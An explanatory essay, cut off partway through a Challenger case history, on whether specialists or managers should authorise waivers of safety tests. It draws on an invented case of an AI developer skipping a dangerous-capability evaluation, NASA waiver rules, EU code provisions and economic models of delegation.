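# Who should have the final say on waiving safety tests: technical specialists or managers

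## What waiving a safety test means and what a signature can decide

Companies and agencies that make hazardous products, from spacecraft to AI models, test them before release. Sometimes a test does not fit the schedule, and someone proposes skipping, shortening or narrowing it. A safety test is a planned check, required by a rule or policy, whose result can stop or change a release. AI developers usually call theirs safety evaluations. A waiver is permission to go ahead without meeting a requirement, in this case the requirement to run a safety test in full. The dispute is over whether that permission should come from the specialist who understands the test or the manager who answers for the product and its schedule.

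In an invented case, an AI developer plans to release a new model in ten days, a date it fixed months ago. Its own policy first requires a dangerous-capability test, which measures how much the model could help someone with little training make a pathogen more harmful. The test takes three weeks and nobody has started it. The test lead, a virologist, wants to take the three weeks. The head of product has promised customers the release date and wants to keep it. The chief technology officer, who is senior to both, has a doctorate in machine learning, can read the test lead's statistics without help, and will lose part of a bonus if the launch slips.

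Residual risk is the risk that remains after tests and safeguards. Skipping a test doesn't make the model more dangerous, but the developer loses a chance to find a problem and act on it, for example by adding a filter or holding the model back. Whoever signs the waiver is therefore largely accepting that the size of the risk is unknown, which makes it hard to complete a form that requires an estimate.

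### Four ways a test goes unrun

The open way to skip a safety test is through a formal waiver, and NASA, the American space agency, defines the terms for this in detail. *Management of Safety and Mission Assurance Technical Authority (SMA TA) Requirements* (NASA, 2010) uses "relief" to cover waivers, deviations and findings that a requirement does not apply. Waivers and deviations differ there only in timing. A deviation releases a project from a requirement before the requirement goes under configuration control (the formal freeze after which changes need approval), and a waiver does so afterwards. *Deviation and Waiver (D/W) Process* (2023), the procedure of NASA's Ames research centre, distinguishes them by content instead. Under that procedure, a deviation substitutes an alternative for the requirement, and a waiver authorises not complying with it.

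The Ames distinction is probably the more useful one for safety tests. If the developer drops the pathogen test, that is a waiver, but if it runs a quicker test instead, that is a deviation, and the question becomes whether the substitute is good enough. People ordinarily use "waiver" for both, which is reasonable because in either case the full test is not run and someone should have agreed to that.

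A formal waiver requires substantial documentation. At NASA Ames, the requester must name the exact requirement, justify the request (cost and schedule are relevant), assess the residual risk, state the condition that will end the waiver, and sign. An official who refuses must give written reasons. An administrator then archives the form and periodically reviews the accumulated requests for patterns that might suggest the rule itself needs changing. NASA's agency-wide standard has a faster process for urgent operations, but it still requires signatures from both the senior safety official and the senior manager on site. The permission covers only the immediate operation, for a set time, and the usual officials review it as soon as they can. This process is for unforeseen needs, so a release date scheduled months earlier would be unlikely to qualify.

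The remaining ways often leave no such form, because on paper nobody has departed from the rule.

The head of product suggests shortening the pathogen test to fit the days left, which is eight working days at most. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They can try basic prompts and existing public benchmarks, but they usually have no time to design a new method, adapt an old one or re-run a failed test. A rushed team can overstate a capability, but it is more likely to miss one. Even the full three weeks in the invented case is somewhat short by this measure. Charnock and colleagues rely on published evaluation reports, earlier literature and discussions with experts, not on an experiment that ran the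 same test at two lengths, so their paper doesn't show how much cutting three weeks to ten days would weaken the test. Cuts of this size are ordinary. Outside evaluators had about a week with each of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two models from the AI company Anthropic.

When a safety test is cut short, usually nobody has to sign off on the missing days, because the test still took place. The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits developers to give evaluation teams enough time, and offers at least 20 business days as an example of what suits most risks and methods. Because that figure is only an example, a developer that allows eight days can argue that it has broken no rule and needs no permission, although Charnock and colleagues treat the figure as a requirement.

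How a developer schedules the test also matters. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) compares reviews of fixed length with reviews that end when the evaluators have met criteria set in advance, such as completing a list of specified tests. Fixed periods make it easier to plan staff and system access, but they also make evaluators more likely to run out of time before they can reach a confident conclusion. Under completion criteria, someone would have to ask to stop on day ten, and the departure from the criteria would be visible. A reporting rule can also help make a rushed schedule visible. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for what developers publish about chemical and biological tests, includes a statement of how long the safety team had to weigh the results before release, and treats a few hours or days as a sign of a hurried approach. In the invented case, a test that fills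 all the remaining days would leave no time to weigh the results.

A developer doesn't need a waiver if the testing rule doesn't apply to its product. For example, its policy might cover new models, and the head of product might say this one is an update. NASA's *Waiver FAQ's*, a 2007 guidance document, tried to prevent abuse of such rulings. It defines a requirement as non-applicable when it is not relevant or not capable of being applied, and rules out the argument that "it's too hard, expensive, or time consuming". NASA planned to let fairly junior officials make these rulings because it expected anyone who examined a true case of non-applicability to reach the same conclusion. Officials were to consider treating the request as a waiver if the answer might depend on who gave it, or if lifting the requirement would increase the risk.

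In the invented case, the head of product and the test lead would disagree about whether the model is an update, so the question belongs in the waiver process. The later NASA standard goes further and requires the requester to produce a documented, peer-reviewed analysis before anyone can rule that a safety requirement does not apply. In an organisation without such a step, whoever writes the product description decides whether the requirement applies.

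**Reliance on an earlier product's results.** The chief technology officer points out that last year's model passed the pathogen test and that the new one is much the same. Reuse of this kind can be perfectly sensible, since repeating a test on a nearly identical model uses up specialists' time for little. The European code allows it under conditions. (The safety chapter matters only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models, as the European Commission explains.) A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if:

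- it foresees no materially different way for the harm in question to come about;
- the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, leaving aside minor gains that do not materially raise the risk;
- it knows of no other difference that could reasonably lead to a material increase in risk.

The developer must also allow a safety margin for what it does not know. Suppose the new model scores slightly higher than the old one on a quick biology benchmark. To judge whether that gain is minor, the developer would need to answer almost the same question that the three-week test is designed to answer.

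The starting point of the comparison is another weakness. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* does not require a reference model to have gone through its full risk assessment if the model was already on the market when the code came out in July 2025. The developer must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, but the result used to justify the waiver may come from a less thorough test than the current one. If the model later no longer qualifies as a reference, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

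A "similarly safe" finding also removes the duty to bring in independent outside evaluators. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it also lifts the expectation that the developer will publish a summary of its safety report. The developer still has to keep detailed records for at least ten years, so its files may well contain a trace of the finding, but outsiders would not see it.

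### Advising, vetoing, deciding, overriding, reversing

The effect of a signature on a waiver request depends on which right the signer holds. People often confuse these rights, partly because the same word can stand for different ones. For example, an engineer who "concurs" with a waiver may be giving advice or lifting a veto. In NASA's agency standard, "concurrence" is a recorded opinion with no power to approve anything, but under the 2007 guidance, a waiver cannot go forward without certain concurrences.

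Bain & Company, a management consultancy, has a scheme for separating such roles. It distinguishes people who give input, who may offer facts and judgement but may not block a decision, from those who recommend, agree, decide and carry out. According to a summary of the Harvard Business Review article on the scheme, a proposal needs the assent of people in the "agree" role before it can move forward, while the decider closes the matter and commits the organisation. The scheme's examples are choices such as which markets to enter. Safety tests need two more rights, because what happens after a specialist says no matters a great deal in safety.

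To *advise* is to give an opinion that others may ignore. A *veto* is the right to stop a waiver without the right to grant one alone. To *decide* is to give the final sign-off, which settles the matter inside the organisation unless a higher body reverses it. To *reverse* is to undo a decision afterwards. An *override* is a decision to proceed against the recorded advice of the responsible specialists. If the test lead objected only in conversation, the head of product's decision to proceed is not an override.

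In the hypothetical case, the test lead wants to wait and the head of product wants to ship. Even if neither changes their mind, the outcome depends on who has the right to decide.

| Test lead | Head of product | Someone above them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Decides | No role | The model ships on day ten. If the advice is in writing, this is an override. |
| Holds a veto | Decides | No role | The release waits for the test, unless the two agree on a substitute. |
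| Decides | Advises | No role | The release waits for the test. |
| Holds a veto | Decides | Chief technology officer may override the veto | The chief technology officer settles it, under their own name. |
| Advises | Decides | Board committee may reverse | The model ships on day ten, and the committee can withdraw it later. |

The second and third rows give nearly the same result here, but they would differ if the opinions changed. A test lead who thought the pathogen test was worthless could ship the model on day ten over everyone else's objections if the decision were theirs, but not if they held only a veto, which can block a waiver but not grant one.

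NASA's arrangement resembles a pair of vetoes, one held by a safety official and the other by a manager. The safety official, a specialist outside the project's chain of command and budget, belongs to what NASA calls a technical authority and approves the request as being within policy. The NASA standard states explicitly that, by signing, the official neither accepts the risk nor permits anyone to act on the waiver. A manager senior to the requester must separately accept the risk. If the safety side refuses, the 2007 guidance allows the project only to accept the refusal, appeal to a higher level, or withdraw the request. NASA's safety chief may also overturn any approval given by a delegate.

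The usefulness of a right to reverse a waiver depends on the product. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off when the full result comes in on day twenty-one, after eleven days of exposure. If the developer has published the model's weights (the file of numbers that anyone can download and run), the committee in the last row can no longer withdraw the model.

The policy's default when nobody signs also matters. If the policy forbids release until the test is complete, a missing signature blocks the release, which favours the test lead. If it permits release unless someone objects by a deadline, a test lead who misses the deadline through illness is treated as having consented. All these rights also depend on someone requesting a waiver. If the head of product alone can decide that the model is an update and needs no waiver, the test lead never gets a chance to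 use the veto.

### Who counts as a specialist

A specialist is trained in the hazard or test in question and works on it professionally. A non-specialist manager is responsible for schedule, budget or product and lacks that expertise. A technically competent executive is a senior manager who can follow the specialists' evidence but is also responsible for the product's commercial success. In the invented case, these are, in order, the test lead, the head of product and the chief technology officer.

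The labels "specialist" and "manager" give some indication of what the signer knows and who answers for the result, but not of whether the signer is free to refuse. That freedom requires independence, meaning that the people who gain from the waiver do not decide the signer's pay, budget or career. The chief technology officer fails this condition outright because of the bonus, and the test lead may fail it too if the head of product writes the test lead's annual review.

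The expertise needed also depends on the hazard. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* commits developers to evaluation teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk, and suggests three years' work in a directly relevant field as one qualification. Similarly, the safety director at NASA Ames works out whether each request needs approval from the chief engineer, the chief medical officer, the centre director or the safety director.

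The pathogen test requires two kinds of expertise. The chief technology officer can judge whether the engineers prompted the model well enough to bring out what it can do, and whether the sample of answers is large enough. A virologist is needed to judge whether the laboratory steps in those answers would work, because a machine-learning researcher, however senior, is not a specialist in that subject. But the virologist could be reassured by a low score when the engineers had simply set the model up badly. A policy under which "the specialist signs" would have to specify which of them it means, or require both.

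## Estimating a risk and accepting it: what each side knows and wants

The test lead and the head of product disagree about whether to spend three weeks on the pathogen test. They may hold different beliefs about the model, or they may stand to lose different things if it turns out to be dangerous. Better evidence might settle a disagreement about the model, but it would do little to settle one that comes from having different things to lose. Some arithmetic helps to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart.

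### When a test is worth its cost

A developer should run a test if the loss it can expect to avoid is larger than the cost of testing plus the expected cost of a false alarm:

p·d·L > C + (1 − p)·f·F

On the left, p is the chance that the product has a dangerous fault, d is the chance that the test finds the fault if it is there, and L is the loss avoided by finding it in time, assuming someone acts on the result. On the right, C is the cost of testing, including the delay, f is the chance that the test raises an alarm about a sound product, and F is the cost of that false alarm.

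Suppose p is 2%, d is 60% and L is $500 million. The left side is then $6 million. If C is $4 million, f is 5% and F is $10 million, the right side is $4.49 million, so the developer should test. These figures are invented, and $500 million would be low for a serious outbreak.

If p is 1% and the other inputs stay the same, the left side halves to $3.0 million and the right side barely changes, to $4.495 million. The developer should then waive the test. The break-even chance is about 1.5%, and two competent virologists could easily give estimates of p with one above it and one below.

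If p is again 2% but the firm would bear only a fifth of the loss, because most of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product, the firm's own left side is $1.2 million against $4.49 million. A firm that looks only at its own accounts then waives the test, even though nobody has misjudged the risk. On these numbers, testing would be in the firm's own interest only if it bore about three quarters of the loss or if the chance of a fault exceeded 7%. Such a waiver can look just like an honest one on the form, since both requests could describe the risk as low relative to the cost.

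The same arithmetic applies to the head of product's proposal to shorten the test, as long as one compares the short test with the full one rather than with no test. The full test has a net value of $1.51 million. If a shorter version costs $2 million and still finds 50% of faults, its net value is $2.51 million, and shortening is the right choice. If it finds only 30%, its net value is $0.51 million. Whether to shorten the test therefore depends on how fast detection falls as the test gets shorter, which Charnock and colleagues did not measure.

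No single person in the company knows all six quantities, and mistakes about them hurt different people.

| Quantity | Who can estimate it best | Who suffers if the estimate is too low |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of a dangerous fault | Test lead, with the engineers who trained the model | Mostly the public |
| d, chance the test finds it | Test lead and engineers | Mostly the public |
| L, loss avoided | Nobody in the company; outside epidemiologists in part | Mostly the public |
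| C, cost of testing and delay | Head of product for the delay, test lead for the laboratory work | The developer |
| f, false-alarm rate | Test lead and engineers | The developer |
| F, cost of a false alarm | Head of product | The developer |

The head of product knows things that the test lead probably doesn't, such as whether a three-week delay would lose one customer or forty. L is the awkward row because it is the largest number in the formula and neither of them has much expertise in it.

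Personal incentives also differ from the firm's. The test lead bears none of C or F but would take much of the blame for a missed pathogen risk. Someone who ignored C and F would run every test that had any chance of finding anything. The chief technology officer, whose bonus shrinks if the launch slips, has a reason to run too few tests.

### Moving the knowledge or moving the decision

Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, treat this as a problem of transferring knowledge. They call knowledge "specific" when it is costly to transfer from one person to another. The transfer is complete only when the recipient understands the knowledge well enough to act on it, so buying a physics book does not transfer the knowledge in it. Scientific knowledge is specific in this sense even though it applies everywhere. To make good decisions, an organisation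 can either transfer the knowledge to whoever has the right to decide or give that right to whoever has the knowledge.

In the invented case, moving the knowledge means that the test lead briefs the head of product. An hour's briefing can convey a score and a recommendation, but probably not why a novice would notice and correct a particular wrong step in the model's laboratory instructions. Jensen and Meckling make an observation about firms in general that also applies well to accidents. It is often obvious afterwards that one fact would have settled the matter and that someone could easily have passed it on. But nobody knew beforehand which fact it would be, so the expert would have had to hand over much more knowledge, most of it never needed.

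Moving a decision right to the person with the relevant knowledge has a drawback, because that person may have different aims from the organisation's. Jensen and Meckling consider what happens as a decision right moves down the hierarchy from the chief executive. Losses from poor information fall as the right gets closer to the people with the knowledge, while losses from inconsistent objectives rise as it gets further from the top. The best location is where the sum of the two losses is smallest, though the organisation will still make some bad decisions for each reason.

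Jensen and Meckling's diagram puts the cost of inconsistent objectives at zero when the chief executive decides. That assumption is sensible for judging what's good for the firm, but poor for a safety test when the firm bears a fifth of the loss. They themselves cite pollution as a case where decision-makers don't bear the full cost of what they do. From the public's point of view, the specialist and the manager both have the wrong objectives, so the useful comparison is how far off each one's objectives are.

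### Three signers compared

A deliberately crude model allows that comparison. In it, the right amount of testing, as the public sees it, is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Whoever signs picks an amount, and the public's loss is the square of the difference between that amount and the right one.

An informed specialist knows the right amount of testing but wants b more than that, so the loss is always b². A non-specialist manager doesn't know the right amount, and the best guess is the midpoint, 1/2. The manager also wants m less testing than the public does, and so picks 1/2 − m. The average loss is then 1/12 + m². The 1/12 comes from not knowing the right amount, and is the variance of a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If an executive knows the right amount but shares the manager's wish to test less, the public's loss is only m².

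| Who signs | Average loss | b = 0.1, m = 0.3 | b = 0.35, m = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed specialist | b² | 0.01 | 0.1225 |
| Uninformed manager | 1/12 + m² | 0.173 | 0.173 |
| Informed executive | m² | 0.09 | 0.09 |

A mildly overcautious specialist is by far the best signer, although the executive knows just as much. When the specialist's bias toward extra testing grows to 0.35, the executive becomes the better choice, because only the size of the bias matters between two people who both know the answer. The uninformed manager comes last in both columns and would overtake the specialist only if the specialist's bias, b, passed about 0.42. Ignorance does as much harm here as a bias of 0.29, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1.

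The assumptions in the executive's row are generous, because the chief technology officer in the invented case can follow the statistics but not the virology. If that gap leaves the executive with half of the manager's ignorance, the executive's loss rises to about 0.132, and even the very cautious specialist is again the better choice to sign. Research on expert leaders, mostly from outside safety testing, bears on how much ignorance a technical background removes.

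Squaring the gap also treats too much testing and too little as equally bad, which seems wrong for a pathogen. If a shortfall hurts the public four times as much as an excess of the same size, the informed executive's loss rises from 0.09 to 0.36, while the specialist's doesn't change.

The model also assumes that the manager never asks for advice, nobody has a reputation to protect, the parties meet only once, and knowledge takes no effort to acquire. Economists have studied all four assumptions, and the one about advice matters less than one might expect.

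### What survives when the specialist only advises

The obvious solution is for the manager to ask the specialist and then decide. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed the general case, in which a better-informed sender sends a message and a receiver acts on it in a way that affects them both. They found that the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reports only which range the truth lies in, so the advice is honest but imprecise.

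*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) describes the case in which the sender can say anything without penalty, nobody can check it, and the sender always wants a somewhat higher action than the receiver does. Exact reports can't last under these conditions. If the manager believed whatever number the test lead gave, the test lead would add a margin, and the manager would learn to subtract it. Reports in broad categories are more stable, because moving up a category would lead the manager to do more than the test lead wants.

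In the squared-error model, suppose the manager has no bias (m = 0) and the specialist wants 0.1 more testing than is right. The most informative advice possible has two grades, "a little testing" when the right amount is below 0.3 and "a lot" when it is above. The manager responds to the first with 0.15 and to the second with 0.65. When the right amount is exactly 0.3, the specialist would like 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so the specialist gains nothing by misreporting. The average loss is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if the manager decides without advice and 0.01 if the specialist decides.

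The number of grades falls as the two parties' interests move apart. In this version of the model, once their wishes differ by 0.25 or more, only one grade is left, which conveys no information. The specialist in the first column of the table wants 0.1 too much and the manager wants 0.3 too little, a difference of 0.4, so the manager's loss is 0.173 whether or not the specialist says anything.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that a principal, the person who starts out with the right to decide, does better to delegate to a better-informed agent than to take that agent's advice, as long as their conflict of interest isn't too large relative to the principal's own uncertainty. Bouvard, Jullien and Martimort (2025), in *Economics of Procurement and Organizational Design*, explain why. When the agent only advises, the principal corrects for the agent's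 expected bias, the agent expects the correction, and information is lost. A principal who commits to not overriding the agent loses some control, but the decision then uses everything the agent knows.

Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. According to Bouvard and colleagues, an agent who expects a veto starts distorting again. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, shows that Dessein's finding fails in another model of the same choice, so theory doesn't settle the value of a veto. These papers also study a veto held by the less informed party over an expert's proposal, whereas a safety veto usually lets an expert, such as the test lead, block a proposal from someone who knows less.

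Several features of real safety tests weaken the case for outright delegation.

Many waiver requests offer only two choices, running the full test or skipping it. In these cases the manager needs only a recommendation. Following it gives the same outcome as delegating the decision, so coarse categories cause no loss. They still cause a loss when the decision is how many days to allow or which parts of the test to drop.

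Others can also check some of what a specialist knows. Sobel describes how concealment unravels when senders can prove what they say and can't lie. The sender with the best news reveals it, the next best then has reason to do the same, and so on down. But some claims can't be proved. In his example, a pianist can prove by playing that she plays at least that well, but she can't prove that she plays no better, because she may have held back. Dangerous-capability tests can likewise prove that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. If the model writes out a correct method for making a pathogen more harmful, the test lead can show the transcript to another virologist. If the model fails, nobody can be sure that a better-designed prompt would have failed too. A specialist asking for time to run a test fears a danger she hasn't yet found, so she can offer only advice that others can't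 verify.

Sobel also reports Chakraborty and Harbaugh's result that a person may be credible about how several things rank even when nobody would believe what that person says about the absolute level of each. This suggests that when a test lead calls every test essential, which conveys little, a manager could ask which two of six tests to drop if two must go. The test lead has much less reason to mislead when answering that question.

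Another option is to limit the manager's choices. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013), in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, study a principal whose only commitment is to rule out certain decisions in advance. The remaining decisions are closer to what the agent prefers, so the agent's reports improve, and the principal can be better off than by delegating. A developer could do this with a policy that allows the full pathogen test or a fifteen-day version and nothing shorter. The head of product would still choose, but the test lead would have less to fear from reporting honestly that this particular model looks fairly safe.

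All of this takes the expert's knowledge as given. Deimen and Szalay (2017) show that the ranking of delegation and communication can reverse when the expert chooses what to find out. An expert with the final say learns what serves the expert's own preferred decision. An expert who has to persuade someone else knows that the listener will discount advice based on that kind of information. In the cases Deimen and Szalay identify, this leads the expert to gather information equally useful to both, and communication beats delegation. *Informational control and organizational design* reaches a similar reversal by letting the principal limit how precise the expert's information is. The theory is neat, but deliberately making a safety test less precise seems an odd way to improve decisions about safety.

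### Signing and deciding

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) examines how much each side bothers to learn. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. In its model, a superior and a subordinate each put effort into learning about a set of projects, and each learns either everything or nothing. A superior who has learned the facts picks the project she prefers, but one who hasn't does best to approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because she might pick something worse herself.

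Suppose the superior has a 20% chance of being informed and the subordinate an 80% chance. The superior then makes her own choice in 20% of cases and approves the subordinate's proposal in 64%. In the remaining 16%, neither knows enough and nothing happens. The subordinate effectively makes most of the decisions, although the superior has formal authority over all of them.

Real authority goes to whoever supplies the proposal that an uninformed signer approves, and that isn't always the specialist. If the head of product's team drafts the waiver request and the test lead must clear thirty such requests by Friday, the product team has most of the real authority even though the test lead has the formal authority. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency both give the proposer more real authority. The sooner a decision loses its value, the less carefully the superior checks the proposal.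 They also point out, without modeling it formally, that a subordinate with a proposal the superior would dislike may want to submit it late to reduce the chance of being overruled, and that a wary superior might treat lateness as a warning. A waiver request that arrives ten days before a launch date fixed months ago would deserve such suspicion.

Aghion and Tirole's case for delegating formal authority is that a subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more reason to find things out. If managers routinely set aside a test lead's objections, the lead has less reason to spend a weekend checking an odd result. But the superior learns less after delegating, so a developer that gives the test lead the final say should expect its managers to know less about pathogen risk in a few years. If the two sides' interests differ enough, a subordinate without formal authority may also withhold information,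 because a better-informed superior is more likely to overrule them.

Reputation can ease some of this. Aghion and Tirole describe a superior who has many subordinates and becomes known for overruling them only on important matters, which preserves their initiative on everything else. Reputation should also discourage specialists from exaggerating, since a test lead who has exaggerated on four launches will have trouble being believed on the fifth. This works less well for rare dangers. If faults of this kind turn up once in fifty releases and the test misses some of them, a specialist may go a whole career without being proved right, which makes it hard to tell good judgement from habitual alarm.

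### Who may accept a risk

A common compromise is to divide the problem between the two sides. The specialist estimates p, d and f, the manager supplies C and F, and the manager then decides whether to accept the residual risk. NASA's separate signatures for policy and for risk work roughly like this. The arrangement has clear advantages. A doctorate in virology gives nobody special authority on how much money should count against a death, and when a manager signs for a risk, there is at least a record of who accepted it.

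Fama and Jensen, as Jensen and Meckling summarise them, separate the rights to initiate and carry out proposals from the rights to ratify and monitor them. In large organisations, different people usually hold these two sets of rights. Under that principle, the objection to the head of product signing the waiver is that the head of product requested it, not that he or she lacks expertise.

The claim that managers should accept risks also relies on the idea that they answer for the consequences. *Externalities, Communication and the Allocation of Decision Rights* treats authority as a right to impose costs on others and assigns control, other things equal, to whichever party has the highest stake. The paper is about stakeholders within an organisation, but if its rule were extended to a pathogen risk, it would favour the public, who hold no position in the company. Most of the residual risk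 that the head of product accepts falls on other people. Their claim to accept it is only as strong as the penalty they would face for getting it wrong, or the mandate that someone outside the company has given them.

Philosophers of science have attacked the other half of the division, which gives specialists a purely factual job. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that no amount of evidence makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. The strength required depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, anyone sensible would want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. On this view, a test lead who writes "the model does not give meaningful help to a novice" has already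 weighed the consequences of being wrong, whatever the policy says about who accepts risk.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report a hypothesis's probability without accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to whoever must act. Rudner had already objected that settling on a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey thought this confused having a degree of belief with making a decision.

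The test-value formula partly supports Jeffrey's view, because it takes p as an input and doesn't use a verdict of "safe". It also shows a danger in Rudner's view. If a test lead believes that p is 1% but reports 2% to be on the safe side, the size of the loss has already influenced p before the formula multiplies p by that loss. On the numbers above, counting the loss twice would lead to a test when a waiver was justified.

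In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas applied the argument to an earlier stage of research, where Jeffrey's reply is weaker. She argued that scientists face "inductive risk", the risk of error in drawing a conclusion from evidence, long before they reach the conclusion, when they choose methods and decide what to record as data. Her main example was dioxin research in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver on separate occasions and disagreed about which tumours were cancerous. Someone had to classify the borderline slides before anyone could calculate a probability. Counting them as cancer could lead to regulation that is too strict, and leaving them out could lead to regulation that is too lax.

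A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on such a choice. Suppose developers have tested 150 earlier model updates for this danger and found no faults. A standard rule of thumb for a record with no failures, due to Laplace, estimates the chance of a fault next time as one divided by the number of cases plus two, or 1 in 152. That is about 0.7%, well under the break-even figure of 1.5%, so the developer should waive the test. But perhaps only 50 of those updates were really comparable, because the others involved much weaker models. The same rule then gives 1 in 52, about 1.9%, and the developer should test. The specialist's report would contain a single percentage, although the decision would depend entirely on the judgement about which models were comparable.

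A defender of Jeffrey can fairly say that a hard judgement isn't the same as a value judgement. The test lead could give each record half the weight and report 1.3%. This narrows the objection, but the data don't determine the weights. Someone who knows that the decision changes at 1.5% will find it hard to choose weights without thinking about outbreaks or, if a product team has been calling all week, about launch dates.

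Two other replies are more useful in practice. Isaac Levi argued in 1960 that scientists who commit to shared standards of inference thereby accept common limits on how cautious each of them may be. For safety tests, that suggests fixing the standard of evidence before any particular launch is at stake. The standard should include who bears the burden of proof, since in the hours before the Challenger launch in 1986 engineers had to prove that it was unsafe to fly. Gregor Betz, in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), recommended that scientists hedge their claims until those claims are beyond reasonable doubt, and leave the choices to others. A test lead following Betz would report that the chance lies between 0.7% and 1.9% and explain which assumption produces each end. This range is more honest than a single figure, but it includes the break-even point, and a manager who wants to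 ship will tend to focus on the lower end.

In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas allowed values to influence how much evidence a scientist demands, but not to replace evidence. A test lead may insist on a stricter standard because the harm would be grave, but may not report a fault as a way to stop a launch they dislike. Outsiders can't always tell which of these a test lead has done. It helps if the written advice gives both the 50-model and the 150-model figures, with the reasons for each, so that another virologist can challenge the choice. The developer still needs a rule for what to do when the two figures support different decisions, and the head of product is badly placed to write one ten days before launch.

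## Specialists overruled: Challenger, Columbia and the Boeing 737 MAX

People who want specialists to have the final say usually argue from accidents, not from economics. Their argument has three premises:

1. The specialists knew about the danger.
2. Managers with a schedule to keep made the decision.
3. A decision by the specialists would have been safer.

The standard examples of specialists being overruled are the losses of the space shuttles Challenger (1986) and Columbia (2003) and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX (2018 and 2019). None is a straightforward case of a waived safety test, but in each, specialists asked for a delay, more evidence or a change, and someone senior to them refused. Challenger's engineers wanted to wait for warmer weather, Columbia's wanted photographs, and specialists at the US aviation regulator wanted better protection for a 737 MAX control cable. Official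 inquiries published enough of the record to check the argument against what happened.

### Six waivers of a launch constraint

Each shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the contract. On 28 January 1986 a joint in Challenger's right booster failed, the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

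The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced the trouble with these seals back to tests in 1977. In January 1985, on the coldest launch until then, hot gas got past primary O-rings that were at 53°F (12°C) and blackened the grease behind them. On a flight that April, one primary ring never sealed, and the gas began to erode the backup. Thiokol discovered this in June. In July Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which barred further launches until someone either resolved the problem or gave sufficient reason to think it would not occur on the next flight.

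Mulloy then waived the constraint for six launches in a row. He told the Rogers Commission that the constraint required him to address the problem at the review before each flight, by showing that the latest damage was within past experience and that earlier tests still justified flying. The same manager therefore imposed the constraint, judged whether each flight satisfied it and granted the waivers. The officials above Marshall who gave final permission to launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers, and the Commission found no mention of either in the briefing papers for those reviews.

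The final review for Challenger did not list the O-ring launch constraint as open, because Marshall's tracking staff had marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986. Thiokol had asked Marshall in December 1985 to close the problem, that is, to stop tracking it as an open item, although nobody had fixed it. Asked by the Commission why he drafted the request, Thiokol engineer Brian Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy and a colleague later called that closure an error.

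Enforcing the constraint might have saved the crew, since it applied to every later flight. But Mulloy had imposed it because of damage in a nozzle joint, and the joint that failed on Challenger was a field joint, a type that workers assembled at the launch site. Marshall's report on damage to the field joints carried no such constraint, so an official who strictly enforced the nozzle-joint constraint could still have accepted a repair to that joint and let Challenger fly.

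### The night before launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time the next morning. Thiokol's engineers in Utah met and grew alarmed. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's director of the motor project, who was at the launch site in Florida, asked his colleagues to prepare a recommendation and to involve Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering. According to the Rogers Commission, McDonald wanted an engineering decision, not a programme management decision.

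At 8:45 that evening a teleconference connected Utah, Marshall and the launch site. The Commission noted that no one had thought to invite a safety representative.

Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, argued that cold would make the rubber harder and slower to fill the gap as a joint opened. Thiokol's bench tests supported this. When engineers pulled the metal surfaces apart, an O-ring at 100°F (38°C) kept contact, one at 75°F (24°C) lost it for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50°F (10°C) had not regained it after ten minutes. Thiokol estimated that the backup ring in a real joint had little chance of sealing after about a third of a second. But someone on the call pointed out that a flight the previous October had leaked at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had leaked far more. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

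Lund then presented the engineers' recommendation not to launch with O-rings colder than 53°F. That limit was easy to attack because it was the temperature of the coldest previous flight, not one that a test had found to be safe. That flight had also had the worst leak in a field joint.

NASA's side attacked it. Mulloy said that the data did not change the existing case for flying, and he objected to a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch. He also remarked, perhaps while Thiokol was off the line, that such a limit might prevent a launch until April. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by Thiokol's reasoning. Yet Hardy added that he would not recommend launching against the contractor's objection, and Thiokol's programme manager, Joe Kilminster, had already declined to recommend a launch. Thiokol's objection was therefore, for the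 moment, close to a veto.

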